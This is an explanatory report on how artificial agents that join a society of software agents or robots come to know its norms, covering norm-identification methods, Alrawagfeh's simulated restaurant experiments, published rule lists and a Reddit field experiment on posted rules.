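# Agents that do not know a society's norms, and whether they must find them out

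## Norms, institutions and agents that join them

An artificial agent that joins an established group often does not know what the group forbids, requires or allows. Computer scientists study this problem in research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents or robots that act under shared rules. The problem raises the questions of how the agent should plan when it does not know an action's status, and whether it is responsible for finding out.

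*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar rules, describes the unwritten expectations that new staff meet in a residential home. These include where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how to change the television channel, and how people line up when snacks arrive. A new colleague learns most of this by watching others and noticing corrections and disapproving looks. A care robot on its first day faces the same task. Even with an excellent map of the building, it may not know that its shortest path to the snack trolley cuts through a queue.

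### Norms and sanctions

In this report, a norm is a shared rule that prohibits, requires or permits behaviour, and that an agent is physically able to break. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, use the word to mean "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", rather than an average or a typical pattern. If every resident happens to drink tea at four o'clock, a robot that brings coffee surprises them but breaks no norm. The paper also describes norms as soft constraints, meaning that some agents will not comply and the system needs a way to deal with violations.

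The three deontic types, named after the branch of logic that studies them, are prohibition, obligation and permission. A prohibition covers what an agent must not do, an obligation what it must do, and a permission what it may do but need not. Alrawagfeh (2015), in *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, ties all three to punishment. In a given context, an action is prohibited if doing it is subject to punishment, obligatory if not doing it is subject to punishment, and permitted if doing it is not. An observer can therefore look for punishment as a sign of a norm, but on a literal reading, a prohibition that nobody enforces becomes a permission.

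Some researchers in the field do not accept that norms need punishment behind them. *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) describes a bottom-up view on which agents often conform because their goals happen to coincide or because they feel part of the group. On this view, formal penalties are often unnecessary because blame and exclusion are enough. It is therefore safer to define a sanction broadly, as any penalty or visible disapproval that follows the violation of a norm, such as a fine, a frown or a bad reputation. Simulations usually represent a sanction as a number. Li and colleagues, for instance, subtract a fixed penalty from the newcomer's task reward at every step on which it draws a sanction.

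Designers can also make violations impossible, which is called regimentation. The alternative, enforcement, leaves the forbidden action possible and deals with violations afterwards. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, remark that a constraint an agent cannot break looks less like a norm than like a law of physics. In their banking example, the bank's software can guarantee that an account never goes below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so a rule against that needs enforcement.

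Some early systems relied on regimentation. In one electronic auction house, software intermediaries blocked buyers and sellers from doing anything the rules forbade. In their survey *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt judge regimentation rarely desirable, because a rigid system may put agents off joining and the blocking device can itself fail.

Norms are easier for a newcomer to discover under regimentation than under enforcement, because a forbidden move fails and the newcomer can learn from the failure. Under enforcement, the move works. The robot that cuts through the queue reaches the trolley, and the only sign that it has broken a norm is how the people around it react. If they do nothing, the robot learns nothing or wrongly concludes that cutting through is allowed.

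How often an agent doesn't know a society's norms depends on who may enter. In a closed system, all the agents have the same design and pursue common objectives, so the designer can program the rules into them. In an open system, agents with different designers and owners may join and leave. Electronic marketplaces are the standard example, and a care home with robots from two manufacturers would be another. Artikis and Pitt leave entry and exit out of their definition. They call a system open when its members' internal workings are not public, its members need not share an overall aim, and nobody can predict how they will interact. Under either definition, no single designer can guarantee that every member knows the norms.

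### Rules that create facts

The norms discussed so far, such as prohibitions and obligations, are regulative, which means they govern conduct that would exist without them. People can walk across a room whether or not a rule forbids it. Constitutive rules create the thing they are about. They are usually expressed as "X counts as Y" within some institution, a formula that goes back to the philosopher John Searle. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid. Constitutive rules produce institutional facts, which hold only because of an institution's rules. Artikis and Pitt use property to illustrate how these differ from brute facts. Physical possession of an object is a brute fact, which anyone can observe, while ownership of the same object is an institutional fact.

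An agent can create or change a given kind of institutional fact only if the institution's rules give it the standing to do so. This standing is called institutional power. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give the example of a formal meeting in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*. Banging the table with a mallet closes the meeting if the person holding the mallet has the power to close it, but not otherwise. Lawyers have the same notion. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes a legal power as the ability to perform acts that change someone's legal status, such as concluding a contract of sale.

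Suppose the care robot notices that the home is short of gloves and finds a good offer on an online marketplace. It sends the supplier a correctly worded acceptance. Under the marketplace's rules, only registered buyers can conclude a purchase, and the robot is not registered. No contract comes into force, so the supplier has no obligation to deliver the gloves. The robot's act was invalid, though it may not have broken any prohibition. An invalid act is a different failure from a forbidden one and may be harder to notice, because an act without effect need not provoke anyone to object.

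An agent can also have the institutional power to do something it is not permitted to do. Artikis and colleagues stress that power and permission have no fixed relation, and that it is sometimes useful to forbid an agent to do what it has the power to do. If the robot is registered and exceeds its spending limit on a marketplace that treats the limit only as a prohibition, the purchase is valid and the home has to pay, but the robot has violated a norm. Artikis and colleagues therefore specify a society on four separate levels: what agents can physically do, what they have the institutional power to do, what is permitted, prohibited or obligatory for them, and what happens to those who do not comply.

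An institution in this literature can be informal. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) define one as a set of roles, actions and artifacts (the objects involved), together with the norms that link them. Football, for example, has the role of goalkeeper, the action of defending, the artifacts ball and goal, and norms such as allowing a goalkeeper to handle the ball inside the penalty area. None of these is tied to a particular person or place, so to play, a group has to supply what the paper calls a grounding, a mapping from the abstract institution to the concrete surroundings. When children start a game in a meadow, two trees become the goalposts, the meadow becomes the field and a boy named Tom becomes the goalkeeper. With a different grounding, the same institution can govern a match between robots.

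An agent can know all the rules of an activity and still not know how they apply in a particular place. For example, a robot that knows all the laws of football but arrives halfway through a game in a meadow does not know which trees the players are using as the goal.

### What a newcomer may not know

A society's normative state is what is prohibited, obligatory and permitted at a given moment, and for whom. It depends on both the rules in force and the facts they create, so it can change from minute to minute while the rules stay the same. In an auction, a winning bid may oblige the bidder, and no one else, to pay before the auctioneer closes the sale. In a ballot, a voter may vote after the chair has called for votes and before the chair closes the ballot. Some systems track the normative state explicitly. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar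 and colleagues, 2006) proposes a social layer that represents the agents' normative positions and manages them with rules that operate on the current state of affairs.

A newcomer may be ignorant of the normative state for different reasons. The robot in the care home may not know the rule that nobody walks through the snack queue. Or it may know the rule but not the institutional fact that triggers it, which is that residents in this home queue by sitting on the chairs along the wall rather than standing in line, and the order of the chairs counts as the order of the queue. Finally, the robot may know both but not know how strictly the staff enforce the rule. Cutting through might bring a frown, removal from the room, or nothing on most days.

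Each of these gaps takes different evidence to fill. A printed list of house rules would supply the missing rule but would not resolve the robot's confusion about the chairs, which somebody could do by pointing at them. Strictness is harder to learn, partly because it may not be settled anywhere. Noriega and colleagues distinguish norms whose sanctions follow in every case from norms whose sanctions depend on the enforcer's judgement. An agent that means to comply whatever the penalty does not need to know exactly how strict a rule is. But if it has to learn the rules by watching for sanctions, it will have difficulty detecting a rule that people enforce one time in twenty.

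How much ignorance matters also depends on how the agent decides what to do. Much of the research assumes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a design that takes its terms from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are states of affairs it could try to bring about, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. The agent also has a plan library, in which each plan lists the actions or sub-goals for reaching a particular goal. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives, chooses a goal, picks a plan for that goal from the library and carries it out. For example, the care robot might have two plans for bringing a resident a snack, one that goes straight across the common room and a longer one that goes round by the corridor. If it considers only distance, it takes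 the first. To take norms into account, it needs a way to rank that plan lower or rule it out. The programmer, who may have written the library years earlier for a hundred different homes, could not have included this home's norms.

### How the question arose

For a long time the field hardly asked where that information would come from. The influential work on artificial social systems by Yoram Moses, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoav Shoham, from the 1990s, regulated agents by means of social laws that a designer fixed before the system started to run. In the formal version that Artikis and Pitt summarise, Able<sub>i</sub>(w) is the set of actions that agent i can physically perform when the world is in state w, and Legal<sub>i</sub>(w) is the set that the laws allow it. Any physically possible action that no law prohibits counts as legal (a convention later known as the sealing principle). The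 legal actions have to satisfy three conditions:

- Legal<sub>i</sub>(w) ⊆ Able<sub>i</sub>(w), so that the laws never allow the impossible.
- Legal<sub>i</sub>(w) ≠ ∅, so that the agent always has at least one legal action.
- Agent i knows which actions are in Legal<sub>i</sub>(w).

The last condition, "epistemological adequacy", rules out the care robot's situation by definition. That was reasonable for the intended applications, such as mobile robots on a grid or an automated assembly line, where one designer could give every machine the laws in advance.

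Later researchers more often changed where an agent's knowledge of the norms comes from than questioned whether the agent has it. Some had a leader or legislator assign the norms. Others built electronic institutions, in which an agent takes up a defined role and exchanges messages within scenes whose protocols the designers have specified. In their 2007 overview, Boella and colleagues list three origins for an artificial agent's norms: people can design them, an institution can impose them on those who join, or they can emerge among the agents. Emergence is the hardest to reconcile with the assumption that newcomers know the norms, because emergent norms may have no author who could give newcomers a copy.

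By 2008 researchers had begun to question the assumption that agents know a society's norms. Boella and colleagues report a consensus definition of a normative multi-agent system from a workshop of that period. The definition includes mechanisms to communicate and detect norms, partly because agents can join an open system without knowing its norms. When the workshop voted on next-generation scenarios, more than half of the votes went to social settings such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, and fewer than a fifth went to the older e-commerce settings with central institutions. Boella and colleagues also expected that participants in virtual worlds would break norms out of distraction or ignorance and gain nothing by it. Work on planning changed more slowly. In 2015 Alrawagfeh objected that its models still assumed the agent had complete knowledge of the normative state.

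Researchers who do not assume that an agent already knows a society's norms have to explain how a newcomer comes to behave acceptably, and they offer three explanations. One is that the newcomer must find out the norms for itself, from what it observes and what happens to it. Another is that the society must make its norms known to those who enter. The third is that the agent can conform without representing norms at all.

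## The view that the newcomer must find out the norms

Some researchers hold that a newcomer must find out the norms for itself because designers cannot list all the norms of an open system in advance. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives an example from Second Life, where a new resident visits a virtual park and wants a drink from a fountain. She does not know whether she has to buy a cup at the sponsor's booth, whether she may carry her drink into every part of the park, or where to leave the empty cup. Even if she learns these norms, they may not hold in other parks, or in this one on her next visit. The paper also gives the example of an auction site, where a newcomer may not know that the house bars anyone who has won three items of one type in a row from bidding for a fourth, so that others get a chance.

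A list of norms can also go out of date. Many restaurants that once permitted smoking now prohibit it. According to the same paper, norms may change faster in virtual environments, because the membership of an open society keeps changing. An agent therefore has to learn which norms hold when it arrives and notice when norms later appear or lapse.

Alrawagfeh gives reasons for a newcomer not to rely on asking members what the norms are. Agents from different designers may have no concept of a norm, or may use another term for it. Others understand the question but have an interest in giving a false answer. Even honest members may give a long list of norms, most of which have nothing to do with what the newcomer wants to do.

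A newcomer also benefits from finding out a society's norms, because it may lose time, money or reputation if it ignores them. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues tested this benefit in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (2010), using a simulation with two parks, only one of which had agents that punished littering. Litterers did better in the park without punishment, non-litterers did better in the other, and over time each group moved to the park where it did better. Agents that only compared how well they were doing in each park eventually separated this way, but agents that could also infer the norm against littering did so about 100 iterations sooner.

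For these reasons, Alrawagfeh writes that "it is the duty of the agent to detect norms" and to adapt its behaviour to them. He drops the usual assumption that agents know the norms beforehand, so somebody has to find them, and he gives the job to the agent. He does not derive the duty from any moral or legal principle, and he lists it among the assumptions that limit his work. In the thesis's abstract, agents have the duty because their knowledge is incomplete, but in the last chapter he assumes the duty first and then says that he also needed to assume incomplete knowledge.

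"Duty" here means that the design assigns the newcomer the task of finding out the norms. Alrawagfeh's agent acts from prudent self-interest, and he remarks that self-interested agents should not obey norms mindlessly unless they benefit from it. Whether a newcomer that fails to inquire has wronged anyone is a separate moral and legal question.

He does have an engineering argument for building norm detection and norm use together. Planning researchers could represent norms in as much detail as they liked because they assumed that the agent already had them. An agent that has to detect norms can plan only with the kinds it can detect. If it cannot detect an obligation to tip, for instance, having a planner that could handle one does not help.

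### Working back from sanctions

The most direct way to find a norm is to break it and be sanctioned. Savarimuthu (2011), in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, points out that a newcomer cannot do this systematically, because there are too many possible actions and some would be undesirable to perform just to see whether they bring a sanction. When an agent breaks a norm by accident, the sanction still suggests a possible norm to check against later experience. A newcomer can avoid punishment by watching other agents, but it may not know which of several recent actions provoked a sanction. Savarimuthu therefore recommends that agents combine doing, watching and asking.

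He tried the combination in a simulation of 100 agents that had to settle on one side of the road to drive on. Agents that learned from their own encounters, watched another agent and asked a third about its experience reached agreement fastest. This is weak evidence about norms because the agents learned a convention. Two drivers who chose different sides each lost a point, but nobody disapproved of either.

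Alrawagfeh calls the method of Savarimuthu and colleagues one of the most popular in norm identification, the process by which an agent works out which norms hold. Their agent first watches others and later asks questions. It stands in a simulated park and records what the other agents do, such as moving, eating and littering. It can already recognise some events as sanctions, such as one agent yelling or shaking its head at another. Whenever it sees a sanction, it stores the last few events involving the punisher and the punished agent as an episode. After collecting several episodes, it counts how many contain each action and each ordered sequence of actions. Any action or sequence whose count passes a chosen threshold becomes a candidate norm. The technique is a form of association rule mining, which retailers use to discover, say, that people who buy nappies often buy beer.

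*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, a longer version of the work, gives an example with ten episodes of three events each. All ten include both eating and littering, and four include moving. A threshold of 50 per cent excludes moving and leaves four candidates: eating, littering, eating followed by littering, and littering followed by eating. The park has a norm against littering only, but the agents that litter have also been eating, so both actions appear equally often. The observer therefore asks a neighbour whether the society prohibits eating. If the neighbour says no, the observer asks about littering. When the neighbour says yes, the observer stores the norm and continues through the list in case the park has another.

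*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two reasons for watching before asking. By watching, the agent learns which norms matter in its present context, so it can ask a short, precise question instead of requesting the whole rule book. It also depends less on informants, because it already has evidence for a few candidate norms. According to the paper, however, this does not solve the problem of lying, since a neighbour can answer a precise question falsely too.

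How quickly agents identify a norm depends heavily on whom they can ask. In a park with 50 non-litterers, 46 litterers and 4 punishers, all the agents had identified the norm by iteration 91 if they asked only punishers. If they could ask any agent that had already identified the norm, they needed 7 iterations. Early on, only the punishers could confirm the norm, but each agent that learned it could then pass it on. Agents could also pass on a mistaken norm in this way.

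A punisher in these simulations acts on what the paper calls a personal norm, a value of its own that the rest of the society may not share. In one run, an agent that punished eating left a park at about iteration 440, and one that punished littering left at about iteration 463. By iteration 560, no agent in that park held either norm. A single agent with the power to punish could create a norm, but the norm lasted only a little longer than its enforcer stayed. If a norm is a shared rule, the observer may have learned only what one individual punishes. Asking the neighbours doesn't necessarily correct this, because they may have learned the rule from the same individual.

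Norms disappeared in that run partly by design. An agent that uses the method checks whether its norms still hold, at first every five iterations and then less often if nothing changes. It deletes any norm for which it finds no evidence of sanctions. The paper acknowledges two possible explanations for an absence of sanctions. There may be nobody left to punish violations, or all the members may have accepted the norm so thoroughly that nobody violates it. In the second case, an agent that has deleted the norm may break it, receive a sanction and have to learn it again.

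### Learning what is permitted

Alrawagfeh regards this deletion rule as a serious flaw. Suppose an agent has learned that drivers may not run red lights. If it then sees no violations or punishments for some time, it deletes the norm, so it forgets sooner when other drivers behave better.

His remedy is for the agent to keep a prohibition until it has positive evidence against it. The agent gives up the rule about red lights only after it has seen several drivers run them without punishment. So it must learn permissions as well as prohibitions, and it learns permissions from ordinary events that no sanction follows. Permissions also let a newcomer start with actions that others have evidently performed safely, without waiting for somebody to be punished.

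Alrawagfeh's agent keeps a queue of recent events for each agent it can see. When it observes a sanction, it searches the queues for a possible prohibition. When one agent's queue fills with ordinary events, it searches for possible permissions. It stores the prohibitions and permissions it finds in separate bases and never keeps the same action or sequence in both. If it verifies that a prohibited action is now permitted, it deletes the prohibition, and if it verifies that a permitted action is now prohibited, it deletes the permission.

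His worked example uses queues of four events, with E for an ordinary event and S for a sanction. The newcomer has observed two agents:

- Agent A: (E2, E2, E3, S)
- Agent B: (E3, E2, S, E1)

Something that happened before each S presumably caused it. From A's queue, the newcomer forms every sequence it can make from E2, E2 and E3 by leaving events out and keeping the rest in order. After removing duplicates, it has (E2), (E3), (E2, E2), (E2, E3) and (E2, E2, E3). In B's queue, E1 came after the sanction and cannot have caused it, which leaves (E3), (E2) and (E3, E2). The newcomer then combines the two lists and keeps only the sequences that occur more than once, which are (E2) and (E3). Because order matters, (E2, E3) and (E3, E2) are different sequences, and each occurs only once.

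The result is two candidate prohibitions, E2 and E3. The two punished agents had each done both, so the newcomer cannot tell from these queues whether the society prohibits E2, E3 or both.

A run of k events yields 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 sequences, counting duplicates, so three events yield 7 and seven yield 127. Long queues therefore require much more computation. With a short queue, however, the newcomer misses any sanction that arrives after the offending action has left the queue.

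The search for permissions works in a similar way but keeps the duplicates, because each repetition without a sanction counts as further evidence. Suppose A's queue is now (E2, E2, E3, E4) and B's is (E3, S, E4, E1). In B's queue, only the events after the sanction are useful, and none of them repeats. In A's queue, E2 and the sequences (E2, E3), (E2, E4) and (E2, E3, E4) each occur twice, so they become the candidate permissions.

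E3 alone does not qualify, because A performed it only once. Oddly, E2 followed by E3 does qualify, because the newcomer can pair that single E3 with either of the two E2s and so counts one unpunished event as two pieces of evidence for the pair.

### Asking and inviting

Candidate norms of both kinds need confirmation. In the procedure that Alrawagfeh adopts from Savarimuthu, the newcomer asks several members (three in Alrawagfeh's experiments) whether the candidate is a norm. It accepts the majority answer, so one unreliable informant cannot mislead it.

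A majority offers less protection if its members share an interest in deceiving the newcomer. Alrawagfeh explains the incentive with two agents called Fan and Thermo. Fan asks whether it is allowed to open the window, so Thermo can guess that Fan wants to. Thermo also wants the window open, so it replies that opening it is not prohibited, although it knows otherwise. Fan opens the window and is punished, while Thermo gets the fresh air. If everyone in the room is too warm, asking three agents instead of one will not help Fan.

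Alrawagfeh instead has the newcomer invite other agents to perform the action, without mentioning norms. The newcomer uses the Contract Net protocol, a standard procedure by which software agents hand out tasks, to send several members a call for proposals describing the candidate action. A member willing to perform the action proposes what it wants in return, and an unwilling member refuses. If most of them refuse, the newcomer concludes that the action is prohibited. If most make proposals, it concludes that the action is permitted. If they ignore the call, it drops the candidate action. For instance, to find out whether it may buy a certain book, the newcomer invites buyers in a book-trading system to submit proposals for buying it.

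The newcomer never wants anyone to carry out the task, so it rejects every proposal that it receives.

An agent can respond to such an invitation without any concept of a norm, as long as it understands the protocol and can perform the action. Inviting guards against false permissions better than against false prohibitions. If Fan invites Thermo to open the window, Thermo can no longer arrange for somebody else to take the punishment, because Thermo would be punished itself if it offered to do the job. But a member that wants to keep a newcomer away from a profitable activity can decline to take part in it at no risk to itself, and the newcomer will record a prohibition that does not exist.

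### The restaurant experiments

Alrawagfeh tested the design in a simulated restaurant with 22 agents: a supervisor, a newcomer and 20 customers. The customers can reserve, eat, drop things, pay, smoke, tip, yell and leave. They choose among these actions at random, so a customer may eat before reserving a table. Dropping things, smoking and yelling are prohibited, and the supervisor sanctions customers who do them. The newcomer keeps a queue of eight events for each agent. Alrawagfeh tried queues of up to 256 events, but in this restaurant the longer ones gave the newcomer no further information about the prohibitions.

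The first experiment tested whether the newcomer could keep up with a change when it verified candidate norms by asking direct questions. After it had identified the three bans, the restaurant banned tipping and lifted the ban on dropping. The newcomer detected the ban on tipping at about event 78 but did not detect the repeal until event 140. In the meantime, it believed there were four bans when there were only three. The delay probably comes from the settings, because a single sanction starts the search for prohibitions, whereas the search for permissions starts only after eight ordinary events in a row from the same customer.

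A second experiment compared this way of noticing repeals with Savarimuthu's deletion rule. This time the same change took place at event 45, by which time both types of newcomer had usually found the three original bans. The agent with the deletion rule dropped a ban after a set number of searches failed to find it again. With a limit of 10 searches, it wrongly dropped bans still in force. Limits of 25 and 50 made this mistake rarer, but the agent then took longer to notice a real repeal. Alrawagfeh's agent avoided the mistake and still noticed the repeal after fewer events than a deletion-rule agent with a high limit.

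This supports his objection, but the random customers also make it easier for his remedy to work. As soon as the restaurant lifts the ban on dropping things, some of them do so and go unpunished. People who are used to a ban may keep observing it out of habit long after it has ended, and a newcomer that waits to see unpunished violations would then keep the obsolete rule indefinitely. Alrawagfeh's agent therefore tends to retain obsolete rules, while Savarimuthu's tends to forget rules that still hold. For a care robot, retaining an obsolete rule will often be less harmful than forgetting a current one, unless the obsolete rule stops it from helping someone.

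In the third set of experiments, ten of the twenty customers had no concept of a norm and could not answer questions about norms. The table gives the average number of events, over ten runs, that the newcomer observed before it identified one, two and all three bans.

| Bans identified | Verification by asking | Verification by inviting |
|---|---|---|
| One | 46.6 | 17.6 |
| Two | 95.0 | 31.8 |
| Three | 165.5 | 43.4 |

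Inviting was almost four times as fast as asking when half the members could not answer a direct question, and the size of this advantage depends on that proportion. In the second experiment, where all the customers knew the norms, the newcomer found the same three bans after an average of 44.6 events, close to the 43.4 it needed with invitations. This suggests that inviting makes up for informants who do not understand the question, but there is no evidence here that it is faster when everybody does.

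Alrawagfeh then changed the norms again to test verification by invitation. The restaurant banned tipping and lifted the ban on smoking after event 44. The newcomer recognised the ban on tipping at event 62 and the end of the ban on smoking at event 92. At event 92 it also lost the ban on dropping, which was still in force, and recovered it only at event 110. Because a ban disappears in this design only when the agent verifies the same action as permitted, the newcomer must have classed dropping as permitted for those 18 events. Alrawagfeh presents the episode as a demonstration that the agent keeps its norms consistent. The norms were consistent in that dropping was never in both bases at once, although the agent had it in the wrong one during that period.

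### Outside the restaurant

The method treats an unpunished action as evidence of a permission, so it matters that the simulated supervisor enforces its bans reliably. Many enforcers are less thorough. In one of the simulations in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, the agents that disapproved of eating in the park punished only 5 per cent of cases. At that rate, an agent that eats there twice has about a 90 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.95) of escaping punishment both times. Alrawagfeh's procedure requires only two unpunished occurrences in one queue to make eating a candidate permission.

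The verification step might catch the error if the members answer honestly that eating is prohibited. An invitation is less likely to catch it, because members who know that the rule is seldom enforced may be happy to accept, so weak enforcement can distort the replies the newcomer gets as well as what it sees. The error is still an error under Alrawagfeh's punishment-based definition of permission, because a rule enforced one time in twenty still makes the action subject to punishment, and the newcomer will eventually be caught.

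The random customers make the restaurant unusually informative. If they choose evenly among the eight actions, three in every eight of their actions are violations. If only one action in a thousand broke a rule in a real restaurant, a newcomer would have to watch 375 times as many actions to see the same number of violations. The event counts from the experiments are useful for comparing one procedure with another, but they are a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need in an orderly place. Learning permissions helps there, because orderly behaviour supplies plenty of examples of what is allowed, but it does not reveal that an action is prohibited if nobody ever does it.

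Both designs also assume that the newcomer can recognize a sanction. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, and they rely on the agent's past experience to solve it. A care robot, for example, has to work out whether a nurse is frowning because of the robot, a resident or the time.

Some sanctions come too late for the newcomer to connect them with the action, like a speeding fine that arrives days after the offence. Others are invisible to an observer. Savarimuthu notes that it is hard to mine norms in a society that lowers offenders' reputation scores instead of rebuking them openly. A rogue punisher that sanctions actions at random also makes norms harder to find out. Savarimuthu and colleagues did not test this case, but they suggest that the newcomer could ask the punisher for its reasons, which assumes that a rogue would answer honestly.

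Where sanctions are hard to see, an agent may learn more from what members say to one another. Alrawagfeh describes a design by Giulia Andrighetto and colleagues in which the agent listens for statements such as "You must answer when asked" or judgements such as "Not answering when asked is impolite", and from either tentatively concludes that one must answer when asked. The design includes further checks on whether this belief corresponds to a norm, but Andrighetto and colleagues had not implemented them when Alrawagfeh wrote. Other researchers infer norms from the plans that members appear to be following, so the observer does not need to see any sanctions.

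Obligations are harder to detect than prohibitions for all these agents. When a customer is punished for not tipping, the omission does not appear in the newcomer's queue of events, so the newcomer would have to consider everything the customer failed to do. Savarimuthu and colleagues propose searching for the missing event, such as a payment not made within a certain time. Alrawagfeh's detector finds only prohibitions and permissions. He leaves detecting obligations to future work, although his planner can handle them if somebody supplies them.

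A member who refuses an invitation may be busy, dislike the task, or suspect the newcomer's motives, so a refusal does not show that a norm prohibits the task. Acceptance can also mislead, because norms often apply to only some members. If the care robot invited the staff to give a resident her medicine, the nurses would presumably agree, and the robot would conclude that giving medicine is permitted, even though it may be prohibited for robots.

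The newcomer can identify the ban on smoking only if most of the customers it invites to smoke refuse. Yet customers in the same simulated restaurant smoke, yell and drop things at random. The method thus depends on members who break the rules when left to themselves but respect them when they reply to an invitation. Some people are like that, but a newcomer has no particular reason to expect it.

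Finally, the invitations are insincere. Members reply because they expect something in return, but the newcomer has already decided to give them nothing. Each of them spends time working out a proposal, and the results leave out this time because the experiments count only the events that the newcomer observes. A single newcomer might do this without consequences, but if many did, members would learn that such calls never lead to work. They could then make false offers without risking having to carry them out, which would bring back Fan's original problem. Or they could stop replying, and the newcomer would have to drop its candidates.

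## The view that the society must make its norms known

On this view, whoever runs a society must make its norms known to the agents that join it. In Alrawagfeh's simulated restaurant, the newcomer watches dozens of events to discover three bans. Alrawagfeh assumes that the members and the enforcing authority already know the norms. It would be simpler for the supervisor to send every new arrival a short message listing the bans.

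One argument for this view is that it saves effort, since a single list of norms can serve every newcomer, whereas newcomers that infer the norms must each repeat the same work. They also make different mistakes. One may wrongly conclude that the park bans eating, while another forgets a ban that still holds. A list can also include obligations, which Alrawagfeh's newcomer cannot detect. Whoever lifts a ban can announce the change immediately, so newcomers don't have to wait until someone does what was banned and goes unpunished.

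Those who run a society usually want newcomers to follow its norms, so they have less reason to lie about them than a fellow member like Thermo, who wanted the window open. A public list is also harder to falsify than a private answer, because members can read it and object.

Even researchers who design newcomers to infer norms accept part of this view. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2013) propose that a newcomer compare the plans other agents carry out with the plans those agents could have chosen, but concede that codified norms can be easy to obtain. A written list is also useful in an orderly society because, as they point out, newcomers there can learn little from sanctions.

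Oren and Meneguzzi nevertheless expect that newcomers to open systems will often have to identify norms with little help. The society may lack the bandwidth to transmit all its norms, the newcomer may not share the concepts in which members express them (the society's ontology), or the norms may be implicit. Bandwidth hardly matters for a list as short as the restaurant's, but the other two obstacles are serious.

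### Ways to inform a newcomer

An electronic institution has fixed roles and scenes, and its designers build the norms into the process of joining. An agent that wants to trade applies for a role, such as buyer, which lets it enter the scenes open to buyers. Software between the agents checks each message against the scene's protocol and can reject, for example, a bid made before the auctioneer has opened the round. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, describes two tools for this. Designers specify the rules, roles and protocols in ISLANDER, and AMELI mediates the agents' interactions while the system runs.

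Accounts of these tools differ on whether an agent can break a norm. Tomic and colleagues write that agents cannot violate norms in ISLANDER, whereas *Institutional AI* says AMELI sanctions violations. Either way, a newcomer gets a clear signal when it breaks or tries to break a rule.

OperA, a framework for designing organisations of agents, allows for violations but attaches norms to roles. *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (2022) explains that an agent takes up a role under a social contract, which sets out the capabilities and responsibilities the role requires. The designers also specify each scene's roles, what marks its start and end, and which obligations, prohibitions and permissions apply during it.

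A care robot that took the role of snack server could therefore receive the norms for serving snacks, and the times when they apply, instead of the home's whole rule book. OperA's designers do not need to know how an agent works inside, so robots from different manufacturers could take the same role as long as each can interpret the contract.

A society without such machinery can rely on a leader. Alrawagfeh mentions 1999 work by Boman that assumes a social authority or legislator establishes the norms. If the leader also announces each norm, every agent present receives it at once. An agent that joins later misses the announcement, so the leader has to repeat it for each newcomer or keep a record.

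A record of past events can help too. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2012), in *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems*, equip a visitor agent to detect a community's norms from the system's log file, from interactions with local agents and from watching them, using whichever of these are available. With a log, the visitor does not have to be present when somebody breaks a norm, and it could search through months of sanctions on its first day. But it still has to infer the norms from the log. If every litterer in the log was also eating, the visitor cannot tell which act was sanctioned, just as it could not from watching the same scene in the park.

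A newcomer with a complete rule book still does not know the normative state, which also depends on the facts that the rules have created. *Deontic Sensors* (Padget, De Vos and Page, 2018) proposes offering normative reasoning as a service that agents can consult on demand. In a talk abstract, Padget describes policy models that interpret agents' actions against norms, both to monitor the agents and to inform their decisions.

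In the care home, such a service could track who is sitting on the chairs along the wall and send the robot the order of the queue, so the robot would not have to work out for itself that the chairs are a queue. But somebody would first have to formalise the home's norms and give the service a way to detect who is sitting where.

### A field experiment with human newcomers

These designs assume that newcomers behave better once they know the norms. J. Nathan Matias (2019) tested this with people on Reddit, a website made up of thousands of discussion communities with their own rules. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* reports the field experiment in r/science, a community with 13 million subscribers for discussing scientific research, where about 1,200 volunteer moderators remove comments that break the rules.

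For 29 days in August and September 2016, Matias's software randomly chose which discussions would have a notice at the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that the 1,200 moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The software then recorded each comment by a first-time commenter and whether the moderators removed it.

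Moderators who could see the notice might have judged comments under it more strictly or leniently. In his summary, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias explains that they altered the community's code so that they would not know which discussions carried the notice. The published analysis covers 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers.

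Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5 per cent chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised this chance by about 8 percentage points. It also raised the number of newcomer comments in these discussions by 70 per cent on average, although some people had worried that strict rules would discourage participation. Even with the notice, moderators removed about four in ten newcomer comments.

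More people commented, so the moderators did not get less work. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, Matias (2016) found that the notice increased comment removals in ordinary discussions by 36.1 per cent. A society that publishes its norms may therefore have more violations to deal with, even though each newcomer is less likely to commit one.

The earlier analysis also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, in which the notice reduced newcomer comments by 65.5 per cent. The published paper appears to exclude these sessions, since removing them from the original 2,214 discussions leaves 2,190. They carried a longer notice that the community was already using, with instructions for students and academics. Matias suggests that its length or its emphasis on expertise may have put people off, but also that these sessions may attract a different kind of commenter. The estimate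 rests on very few sessions, but it suggests that a badly written notice could keep newcomers away.

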